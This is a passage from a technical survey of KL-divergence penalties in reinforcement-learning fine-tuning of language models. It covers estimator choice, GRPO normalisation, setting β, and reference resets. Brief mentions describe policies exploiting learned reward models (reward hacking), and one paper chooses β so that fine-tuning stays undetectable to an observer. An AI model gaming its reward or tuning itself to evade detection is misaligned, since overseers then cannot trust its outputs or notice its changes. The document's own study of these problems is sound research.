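This is the gradient of the forward KL. Using K3 in the loss therefore penalises the forward KL, although its value estimates the reverse KL. Using K3 in the reward gives the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient, so the loss and reward gradients add up to the reverse-KL gradient.

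K2, by contrast, has a biased value but a correct gradient. Differentiating it gives $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla\log\pi$, the same term that K1 contributes to the gradient when it is in the reward. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025) replaced K3 with K2 in the GRPO loss for this reason.

The two-action policy makes the differences concrete. Let $\theta$ be its logit, so that the first action has probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The derivative of $\log\pi$ is then $1-p$ for the first action and $-p$ for the second. At 0.6, K1 is 0.182 for the first action and −0.223 for the second, and K1 in the reward gives

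$$0.6\times0.182\times0.4+0.4\times(-0.223)\times(-0.6)\approx0.097.$$

A positive gradient means that the penalty grows with $\theta$, so the optimiser lowers $\theta$ and the policy moves back towards 0.5.

| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient at 0.6 | Expected gradient at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient of the reverse KL | 0.097 | 0.045 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.097 | 0.045 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
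| K2 in the reward | −0.002 | −0.073 |
| K2 in the loss | 0.097 | 0.045 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.003 | −0.44 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.49 |

K3 in the reward has the wrong sign in both columns. At 0.99, the penalty is 0.19 for the first action and 45 for the second. Policy gradient methods make heavily penalised actions less likely, so the optimiser reduces the second action's probability further, although the policy already takes it fifty times less often than the reference. In a single state, K3 in the reward minimises the reverse KL minus the forward KL, and a policy can lower that difference without limit by driving the probability of any action that the reference takes towards zero. K2 in the reward fails for a similar reason, but more mildly.

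Using K3 in the loss at least gives a gradient that points towards the reference. This gradient is almost exact near the reference, but eleven times too strong at 0.99. For each sampled token, the correct weight on $\nabla\log\pi$ is the log ratio, which K3 in the loss replaces with $1-u$. If a token has become 100 times more likely than under the reference, the correct weight is 4.6, but K3 uses 0.99. If it has become 100 times less likely, the correct weight is −4.6, but K3 uses −99. K3 therefore pushes too strongly to restore tokens that the policy has made much less likely, and too weakly against tokens that it has made much more likely, where K3's weight never exceeds 1.

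In the three-response example at β = 1, treating each response as a single action, using K3 in the loss leads to the forward-KL optimum, which gives the rarest response a probability of 0.47 instead of 0.06. The penalty is therefore a weaker safeguard against strange, overrated text than the formula in the objective suggests.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, argue that even this safeguard is accidental, because all of the regularisation comes from the correction $u-1$, which was included only to reduce noise. Schulman's construction allows any multiple $\lambda$ of this correction, and the choice of $\lambda$ does not change the estimator's average value. When the estimator is used in the loss, however, its expected gradient is $\lambda$ times that of the forward KL, so it is zero at $\lambda=0$.

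### The effect of a token on later penalties

Early tokens in a response determine which states the policy reaches later. Suppose the policy and the reference both choose between tokens A and B with probability 0.5. After A they behave identically, and after B their divergence is 1 nat. Their distributions match at the first token, so a loss that handles each token separately has a gradient of zero there. The true gradient of the penalty with respect to the logit of B is $0.5\times0.5\times1=0.25$, because choosing B leads to the later divergence. Gradient descent on the penalty therefore makes B less likely.

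For a whole trajectory, the gradient is

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{\pi}\,\|\,P^{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\sum_{j\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(a_j\mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j\mid s_j)}\right)\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

Each token's weight includes its own log ratio and those of all later tokens. A token cannot affect earlier log ratios, so their products with $\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ average to zero and drop out. K1 in the reward gives this gradient if the algorithm credits each token with the rewards that follow it. A per-token loss keeps only the terms with $j=t$, even when it uses K2 and its gradient is correct at every state.

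The omission changes the policy that training converges to. With a correct per-token loss, the policy weighs a token by the reward it can expect afterwards, without subtracting the penalties it will incur in earning that reward. In the three-response example, where the first token is A or B, the optimal policy at β = 1 picks B with probability 0.261, while a policy trained with the per-token loss would settle at 0.276. The gap is small because only one further choice follows B, whereas in a long response the loss leaves out thousands of later penalties.

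### What happens in training runs

Tang and Munos first checked the mathematics on a policy with 100 actions, estimating each gradient from four samples. When they minimised the divergence alone, putting K1 in the loss made the divergence rise, probably because the gradient estimates were noise with an average of zero and moved the parameters at random. Putting K3 in the loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, runs with the correct gradient approached the optimal policy, while runs with K3 in the loss converged to the forward-KL optimum.

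With language models, how much the error mattered depended on how far the policy was from the reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition problems from the MATH dataset and plotted reward against KL. Using K1 in the loss led to the most divergence for a given reward. At β = 0.001, using K3 in the loss gave a curve similar to that of the correct per-token gradient. They attribute this to the small divergence, since forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference.

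They then made the reference a 70-billion-parameter model and trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it, with no reward, so the two policies started far apart. The correct per-token gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while K3 in the loss made little progress. The full trajectory gradient did better than either. Subtracting the average penalty of the other responses in the batch, or dropping the earlier log ratios as in the formula above, sped up the reduction further. This experiment tests the penalty's gradient in isolation, with a much larger gap between policies than most reward training produces.

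Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, ran the broadest comparison so far of how K1 and K3 affect a trained model's accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems, graded answers with a checker, and used the starting model as the reference. They tested β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For each prompt, they sampled five responses of up to 1,024 tokens from the current policy, and RLOO compared each response's reward with the average reward of the other four.

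| Setting | Expected gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | forward KL at each token | stable |

With K1 in the loss, stable runs behaved like training with no penalty, as expected. Llama runs were unstable at every β except 0.1. The paper is inconsistent about Qwen at β = 0.1, which is described as stable in the text but unstable in a figure caption. The instability probably comes from noise, which grows with β while the average stays at zero. The collapse with K3 in the reward is expected from the two-action example.

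Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable settings on mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, averaging over three seeds. For Qwen at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by a relative 6.21% in mathematics and 19.06% in the sciences. Llama showed the reverse pattern, with relative gains of 15.94% in mathematics and 3.65% in the sciences. Better preservation of general knowledge under the correct penalty might therefore explain Qwen's larger gain on unfamiliar subjects, but it does not explain Llama's results.

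Using the estimator in both the reward and the loss can also give the correct gradient, since this restores both terms. Shah and colleagues tried it with Qwen at β = 0.1 for 150 steps. K1 in the reward did best in mathematics, K3 in both places did best in the sciences, and every setting with a correct gradient beat K3 in the loss alone. This is evidence that the improvement comes from the correct gradient rather than from something peculiar to K1.

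The reason the correct gradient gives higher accuracy is less clear. At equal β, the two stable settings do not constrain the policy equally, because they penalise different divergences. Smaller values of β gave higher accuracy with both settings, so K3 in the loss may have given lower accuracy because it kept the policy closer to the reference. Shah and colleagues did find a lower forward KL with K3 in the loss, but this setting penalises forward KL and would lower it in any case. They also say their measurements do not explain the difference in accuracy. Comparing the settings at equal divergence would help. Tang and Munos made nearly that comparison, using training reward at low KL, and saw no difference.

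Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs. Training without a penalty did best, and K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward again did harm. So on fresh samples with a reliable checker, a correctly computed penalty gave higher accuracy than a miscomputed one but lower accuracy than no penalty. The experiments did not test K2, learned reward models or responses longer than a few thousand tokens.

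### Penalties inside a normalised reward

The recommendation to put K1 in the reward depends on the training algorithm. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with GRPO on three Qwen3 models, and all three runs collapsed.

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the responses are all correct or all wrong, their task rewards are equal and the group should have no effect. But if the reward includes a penalty, the penalties still vary within the group. Dividing by their standard deviation cancels the coefficient β, so a β of 0.0001 has the same effect as a β of 1.

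Yao and colleagues describe the problem more generally. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success probability of $p$ on a prompt, they show that GRPO with large groups follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of $p$. This objective is not linear in the reward, so subtracting the penalty before the normalisation gives a different result from subtracting it afterwards. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, and neither does Dr. GRPO, the variant that Shah and colleagues used in their other runs. This difference in normalisation probably explains why the papers conflict, though neither tests it directly.

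The remedy, which they call FRPO, leaves GRPO's normalised advantage $\hat A$ alone and corrects it afterwards, token by token:

$$\hat A_t^{\text{FRPO}}=\hat A-\beta\sum_{j\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(a_j\mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j\mid s_j)}.$$

The sum is the weight from the full trajectory gradient, so the gradient term for an early token includes the later penalties that token leads to. Using it adds about ten lines of code and no extra passes through the model. The next table gives Pass@16 in per cent, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

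| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 36.2 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 49.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| GRPO with a penalty in the loss | 50.9 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| GRPO with a penalty in the reward | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| FRPO | 52.2 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

FRPO has a large lead only on the biggest model, and the ordinary loss penalty is slightly ahead on the middle one. With the penalty in the loss, the 30-billion-parameter model started from a higher score than the 4-billion-parameter model but ended with a lower one. This suggests that the baseline runs could have scored higher, so FRPO's lead on the biggest model may be overstated.

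Yao and colleagues prefer K1 to K3 for the future terms because K3 is never negative. Its sum over the rest of the response can only penalize the current token, while the K1 sum can also reward it. Their ablation gives little support for this preference under the reverse KL, since the smallest model averaged 52.4 with K3 and 52.2 with K1. Subtracting an estimated average from the K3 terms did not help.

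### Samples from an older policy

Everything so far assumes that the responses come from the current policy. In practice they often come from a slightly older one, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, because the training code makes several updates from one batch or separate machines generate responses during training. Suppose the old policy and the reference both choose evenly between two actions, and the current policy has moved to 0.6 on one of them. Averaged over the old policy's samples, K1 is −0.0204, although the true reverse KL is 0.0201. K3 averages 0.0213, which is closer and has the right sign, but it is no longer unbiased. According to PyTorch's page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, on tokens from any source other than the current policy, K3 still measures a divergence but estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL.

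The standard correction multiplies each sampled term by the importance weight $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, the ratio used in PPO, to make up for actions that the old policy sampled too often or too seldom. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that GRPO applies this weight to the reward term but not to the penalty, and they worked out the weights that each version of the divergence requires. They read K3 as an exact expression for the unnormalised KL, which extends KL to distributions that need not sum to 1. They therefore consider K3 a legitimate design that needs the right weight, whereas Tang and Munos call its use in the loss a bug.

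*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, adopts such a correction and multiplies K3 by $w$ in the loss. The weight does more than adjust for old samples. Since $w$ depends on the current policy, differentiating the product gives

$$\nabla(wK_3)=w\left(K_3+1-u\right)\nabla\log\pi=w\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi.$$

On fresh samples $w$ equals 1, so it leaves the value of K3 unchanged, but its gradient supplies the missing first term. In the two-action example at 0.99, this term adds −0.44 to 0.49 and gives the true gradient of 0.045. With fresh samples, the corrected loss has the same gradient on every sample as K2 in the loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* justifies the change mainly by pointing to tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference. Uncorrected K3 gives these tokens very large weights. The paper credits the correction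 with more stable convergence.

This makes the penalty correct for the next token at a given prefix. It doesn't restore the effect on later penalties or correct for the old policy having also generated the prefix. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that an unbiased correction at token $t$ would use the product of the weights for all tokens up to $t$. Such products have high variance. If an even choice between two tokens has shifted to 0.52 and 0.48 at every position, each weight is either 0.96 or 1.04, but after 4,096 tokens the product has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 26. GRPO and PPO use single-token weights, which leaves some bias. FRPO does the same, though its penalty is part of the advantage and so receives the same weight as the reward. Tang and Munos mention an alternative, a penalty on the squared log ratio of the whole response, which leaves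 the optimal policy unchanged whichever policy generated the samples. AGRO, the variance-minimising algorithm described earlier, works on this principle.

The experiments on old samples are encouraging. Zhang and colleagues report scores up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO's on two sets of competition problems, AIME24 and AIME25. But their method also clips the importance weights in a new way and periodically replaces the reference policy, so the gain could come from either of these changes rather than from the correction.

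Shah and colleagues tested the four uncorrected settings with deliberately stale samples. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (higher levels let the samples lag further behind the policy) with β = 0.005, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. Training was unstable without a penalty, and also with K1 in the loss or K3 in the reward. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised it, even though both have biased gradients under these conditions. In the final evaluation of the MATH runs, K1 in the reward again did better. Unlike in the runs on fresh samples, the penalty had a clear benefit.

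### Settings in training libraries

A few options in the training software determine whether a run applies the intended penalty. Tang and Munos name TRL and Open Instruct, two open-source libraries, among the projects that differentiate a KL estimate as a per-token loss. Shah and colleagues list the settings in three other libraries that put K1 in the reward.

| Library | Settings for K1 in the reward |
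|---|---|
| verl | turn on `use_kl_in_reward` and set `kl_penalty` to `kl` |
| OpenRLHF | leave `use_kl_loss` unset and set `kl_estimator` to `k1` |
| SkyRL | turn on `use_kl_in_reward` and set `kl_estimator_type` to `k1` |

They add that a fourth library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its loss penalty. The settings for verl and OpenRLHF do not prevent the collapse that Yao and colleagues found, so anyone who uses them with GRPO also has to check whether the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. Defaults can change between releases, and if a paper reports only "a KL penalty with β = 0.01", readers cannot tell whether the policy was constrained by the reverse KL, by something close to the forward KL, or not at all.

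## Setting the strength of the penalty and choosing the reference

Developers must choose β relative to the scale of the reward, because β is measured in units of reward per nat. Multiplying every reward by 10 while keeping β the same has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by 10. Ziegler and colleagues therefore first normalised the reward model so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's samples. With their β of 0.1 for news summaries, a divergence of ten nats gave a penalty equal to one standard deviation of reward.

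GRPO changes the reward scale from prompt to prompt because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. A penalty in the loss is not divided this way, so its strength in the original reward units is β times the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt that the policy solves half the time and about 0.1 on one that it solves 1% of the time, so the same β gives a penalty about one-fifth as strong on the harder prompt.

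### Summing or averaging over tokens

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and the policy diverges from the reference by 0.01 nats at each token, for a total of 10 nats. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.5 if the code sums over tokens, which is half the reward for a correct answer in RLVR. If the code averages over tokens, the penalty is 0.0005. A developer who switches from the sum to the average would have to raise β from 0.05 to 50 to keep the penalty the same.

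This factor of 1,000 applies in full when the code averages only the penalty, for example by subtracting the mean log ratio from the reward. GRPO usually averages both terms. The loss in *ShorterBetter* (2025), for example, sums the reward term and the penalty over a response's tokens, then divides the total by the response's length. This division shrinks both gradients by the same factor, so their balance is the same as if both terms were summed. A logged penalty of 0.0005 beside a reward of 1 therefore doesn't show that the penalty has no effect.

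A summed penalty in the reward also discourages long answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an open reasoning model, notes that PPO, unlike GRPO, penalises the cumulative divergence, which may keep responses from growing longer. For most of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the limit on response length was 32,768 tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of that length would accumulate 328 nats. Even at β = 0.001, the penalty would cancel about a third of the reward for a correct answer.

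GRPO avoids this pressure because its per-token loss omits the later penalties that a token leads to. FRPO corrects this omission, but a developer who wants long reasoning may prefer GRPO's incorrect gradient.

### A fixed coefficient, a budget or a controller

A fixed β is the simplest choice, but it does not determine how far the policy moves from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare.

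The developer can instead set a budget, which is a limit on the divergence in nats. Among policies within the budget, the one with the highest expected reward is the exponential optimum for some β. In the three-response example, a budget of 0.12 nats gives the same policy as β = 1, and 4.2 nats the same as β = 0.2. A budget does not need adjusting when the reward is rescaled, but the same budget allows less divergence per token in longer responses. Ten nats is about 0.4 nats per token for Ziegler's 24-token continuations and 0.01 for the 1,000-token response above.

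The easiest way to enforce a budget is early stopping, which ends training when the measured KL reaches the limit. But the policy at that point may earn much less reward than the best policy at the same KL. In their sentiment experiment, Ziegler and colleagues knew the reward function, so they could estimate the optimum by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them. After two million training samples, PPO's reward was still well below the optimum at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap, but a run that stops as soon as it reaches its budget doesn't get that training.

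A cruder method is to apply the budget after training. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) tried starting coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20, because higher KL values had tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues used a controller, which adjusts β during training to hold the divergence near a target. Write $D_t$ for the measured divergence and $D^{*}$ for the target. After each measurement, the controller takes the relative error, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and changes β in proportion, with a gain of 0.1:

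$$e_t=\min\left(0.2,\ \max\left(-0.2,\ \frac{D_t}{D^{*}}-1\right)\right),\qquad \beta_{\text{new}}=\left(1+\frac{e_t}{10}\right)\beta_{\text{old}}.$$

Take a target of 10 nats, a starting β of 0.05 and measured divergences of 15, 11 and 6 nats.

| Update | Measured KL | Relative error | Clipped error | β before | β after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0500 | 0.0510 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0510 | 0.0515 |
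| 3 | 6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0515 | 0.0505 |

Clipping limits each change in β to 2%, so doubling it takes about 35 updates. That is quick compared with the roughly 1,950 batches in one of the style runs, but slow if the policy drifts within a few dozen batches. The controller also reacts only to the current error, so β still rises at the second update even though the divergence has already fallen from 15 to 11.

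Starting a controller with too low a β can therefore cause the reward to fall later in training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes PPO runs with a controller and a starting β of 0.05. The reward began to fall midway through training because the policy had moved so far from the reference that the penalty came to dominate. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much larger divergence.

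Controllers have since become less common. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, practitioners have returned to a small fixed β, or to no penalty at all in many RLVR recipes. The TRL library included a class for Ziegler's controller until a rewrite removed it.

*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) proposes to compute β instead of tuning it. The paper models fine-tuning as a game in which an observer watches a sequence of outputs and tries to detect the change from the reference. KL divergence suits this game because it governs how many samples the observer needs. The best strategy for the fine-tuned model is to maximise the ordinary penalised objective, with a β that depends only on the reward, the prompts and the reference. This removes the search over values of β, but the computed value is chosen for avoiding detection, and a developer worried about a flawed reward model or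 lost abilities may need a different one.

### Coefficients that vary by sample or token

A single β penalizes good and bad departures from the reference with the same strength. *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with $\beta_0-A$, where $A$ is the sample's advantage, so the penalty is smaller for responses that did better than average and larger for those that did worse.

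The formula can make the penalty negative. If one response in a group of 16 is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others −0.26. With $\beta_0=1$, the penalty coefficient is −2.87 for the correct response and 1.26 for the others, so minimising the loss pushes the policy away from the reference on the correct response. Fan and colleagues clip the advantages to a chosen range, which prevents a negative coefficient only if the upper limit is no higher than $\beta_0$.

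They report strong results in three settings. For images, with a Wasserstein distance as the penalty instead of KL, a 2-billion-parameter model beat models of 4.8 and 12 billion parameters at matching objects with their attributes and at following the prompt's composition. In language model training, the method improved on GRPO and escaped local optima that GRPO could not. A 7-billion-parameter audio model trained with it outperformed two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o Audio, at audio reasoning.

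Like MARA, the reward change described earlier, this scheme is safer with a reliable checker than with a learned reward model. A strange response that the reward model overrates would receive the smallest penalty, or even a negative one.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, vary the penalty by token and leave the reward out of it. They weight each log ratio by how certain the reference is at that point:

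$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[c(s)^{k}\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right],\qquad c(s)=1-\frac{H\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\right)}{H_{\max}}.$$

$H_{\max}$ is the largest possible entropy, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight falls as entropy rises. Suppose there are 20 possible characters and $k=10$. The weight is 0.07 if the reference splits its probability evenly between two characters, and 0.83 if it favours one of them by 99 to 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the even split would have a weight of 0.52, so a method tuned on characters needs a larger $k$ for an ordinary language model.

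One test of the weighted penalty used addition. A GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters learned to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out the steps, and reinforcement learning then trained it on eight digits. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", mostly where the model had to copy a number longer than any it had seen and tended to drop a digit. The reference was noticeably less certain at these tokens than elsewhere. The weighted penalty gave much higher accuracy than the standard penalty, and the gain held over a wide range of $k$. With the standard penalty, the probability of the correct critical token often rose and then fell back to its starting value.

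The test covers one small model and one artificial task. Vassoyan and colleagues also concede that the weight does not help when the reference is confidently wrong, because the penalty then stays at nearly full strength on the token that needs to change.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a penalty that applies only among correct responses. Before training, the reference answers a set of prompts, a checker grades the answers, and the developer keeps the prompts with at least one correct answer. The penalty preserves the relative frequencies of the correct answers but lets the policy change how often it is right. This suits a developer who wants to preserve several solution methods, though it does not directly constrain wrong answers.

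### Which policy to use as the reference

For language models, the usual reference is the supervised model, a frozen copy saved after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that this copy needs no gradients but can still require a lot of compute, because it must process every sampled response in full. In RLHF, using this reference also keeps the policy near the reward model's training data, if that data came from the same supervised model.

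The reference can be a modified version of the supervised model. Ziegler and colleagues divided the supervised model's logits by a temperature of 0.7 or 0.5, depending on the task, and used the sharpened model as both the starting point and the reference. At 0.7, odds of 100 to 1 between two tokens become about 720 to 1, and at 0.5 they become 10,000 to 1. Sharpening makes the samples read better and increases the penalty on rare tokens.

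When training has several stages, the natural reference is the output of the previous stage. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which describes a model for assisting peer review, freezes the expert model from its first stage and penalises departures from it during GRPO. Such a penalty limits drift only within its own stage, so after five penalised stages a model may be far from where it began.

The quality of the reference matters too. *ARMOR* (2026), which presents a method for stabilizing training with samples from an anchor policy, compares training from two checkpoints of the same run, one at peak performance (step 140) and one after performance had dropped (step 200). Performance improved from both but reached a markedly higher level from the step-140 checkpoint. Each checkpoint supplied both the starting weights and the anchor, so the comparison does not show how much the anchor alone contributed.

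*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, suggests that whether to use a reference at all depends on the starting model. Many groups that dropped the penalty started from base models without supervised fine-tuning, where training is meant to move the model away from its initial behaviour. NVIDIA's researchers started from a distilled model that could already write coherent reasoning, and found that a small penalty helped keep training stable and outputs varied.

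### When the reference has too little variance

In robotics, the reference policy is often a network trained to imitate recorded expert movements. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy while a penalty keeps it close to the reference. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) showed how this approach can fail.

The actions here are continuous, such as joint movements, and both policies are normal distributions. If the policy has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reference $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$, the reverse KL in one state is

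$$\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12.$$

The reference's variance is in the denominator of both the penalty and the gradient, where the pull on an action $a$ towards the reference's mean has size $|a-\mu_0|/\sigma_0^2$. In the table, the policy is fixed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean 0.2 away from the reference's, while the reference's standard deviation decreases. The last column is for an action at the policy's mean.

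| Reference's standard deviation | Reverse KL (nats) | Pull towards the reference's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 247 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 24,995 | 200,000 |

No sensible β works for all three rows, and a single run can include states from all of them. Rudner and colleagues found that this happens when the reference is trained to imitate an expert by maximum likelihood. On a task where a robot hand opens a door, the reference's variance was fairly small along the expert's trajectories and collapsed to nearly zero away from them. The penalty therefore pulled hardest where the reference had no data, towards actions that nobody had demonstrated.

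Setting a minimum variance for the reference policy keeps the penalty from exploding but still pulls the policy toward poor actions. Heavier-tailed distributions reduced the problem but did not remove it. Rudner and colleagues replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The penalty then weakens in states the demonstrations don't cover, and the resulting policies significantly outperformed the leading methods of the time on locomotion and hand-manipulation tasks.

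The problem is milder in language models because the penalty on a token grows only with the logarithm of its rarity under the reference. A token with a reference probability of $10^{-10}$ contributes at most 23 nats. Rudner's study is still relevant to Vassoyan's weighting, which relaxes the penalty where the reference is uncertain and so relies on the reference being uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. GPT-2 was uncertain on unfamiliar eight-digit sums, but Rudner's imitation networks were more certain on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so with them the weighting would relax the penalty in the wrong places.

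### Replacing the reference during training

A fixed reference becomes a problem in long training runs. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the policy can diverge significantly from the initial model over thousands of steps. DeepSeek therefore replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, to balance room for exploration against stability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 of these intervals.

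NVIDIA's researchers manually replaced the reference with a recent snapshot and cleared the optimiser's stored state whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving. The first stage of the run ended in instability. After a reset, the second stage continued with the same settings and the scores rose again. This is fairly direct evidence that replacing the reference helped, although clearing the optimiser may have contributed. Later resets coincided with other changes, such as sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, so they are harder to interpret.

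Their explanation is that the KL term increasingly dominates the loss as training goes on. Their β was 0.0001, so a response would need a divergence of 10,000 nats to cancel the reward for one correct answer. Even a penalty this weak can hold the policy where it is on a plateau, because updates depend on gradients and the reward's gradient there is close to zero.

In the *ARMOR* experiments, resetting the anchor every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave a higher peak than never resetting it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also refreshes the reference at fixed intervals, but does so to let answers shorten gradually. Its reward favours short reasoning, and a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

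*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why resets help. Policy gradient training can make the best response rarer even as the average reward rises. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. At the start of training, the second response's probability grows at a relative rate of 6% per unit of training time, while the first's falls at 3%. Because the second response is common and nearly as good as the first, it gains the probability that the other two lose.

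This "coverage collapse" can provably be severe. In one construction, the base model gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. Training that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward first passes through a phase in which that probability is of order $\exp(-1/\sqrt\varepsilon)$, up to constants in the exponent, and recovery takes a correspondingly long time. A penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this, because β must shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$ to allow a final policy within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after the probability has collapsed.

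Resetting the reference to the current policy after each stage allows a large β, because each stage only has to move the policy a short distance. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples and steps this procedure needs depends on how often the base model produces the best response. Their proof covers a simplified model class in which training adjusts only a final layer on top of frozen features.

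### What resets give up

The drawback is that nothing in the objective limits the total distance from the first model. As described in the section on the optimal policy, training twice on the same reward, with a new reference in between, doubles the exponent. After $n$ stages that each reach their optimum, the policy is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(nr/\beta)$, where $\pi_0$ is the first model. A single run with a coefficient of $\beta/n$ would reach the same policy. The table follows the three responses from earlier sections at β = 1.

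| Stage | Probability of the rarest response | KL to the current reference (nats) | KL to the first model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.061 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.259 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.598 | 0.30 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 0.837 | 0.15 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.05 | 4.22 |

The penalty alone would not reveal this drift, because it stays below 0.31 nats and then shrinks while the policy nearly stops giving the response that the first model gave 90% of the time. Real stages usually end well before their optimum, so the table overstates how fast the policy drifts. A team that resets the reference can still log the divergence from the first model, but a person then has to decide when it has gone too far.

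This loss may be acceptable when the reward is reliable. Huang and colleagues count training as successful when it reaches the maximum of the given reward, and their analysis has no separate true reward. DeepSeek's researchers were more careful with learned rewards. They used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's second reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit the reward.

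However, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found on a summarisation task that resetting the reference led the policy to regions where the reward model was more accurate. Their explanation is that training after a reset tends to settle in flat regions, where small changes to the policy barely alter the reward, and that sharp peaks in a learned reward are often errors. If that holds more widely, whether a reward can be trusted depends on more than the policy's distance from the first model.

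### Penalising both distances

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, look for a compromise between a fixed reference and a moving one. Standard PPO restrains the policy twice, with a penalty towards the first model $\pi_0$ and clipping around the current policy $\pi_t$. As training moves $\pi_t$ away from $\pi_0$, they argue, the region that satisfies both restraints gets smaller and excludes good policies. They put both restraints into one penalty:

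$$\beta\left[\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\right].$$

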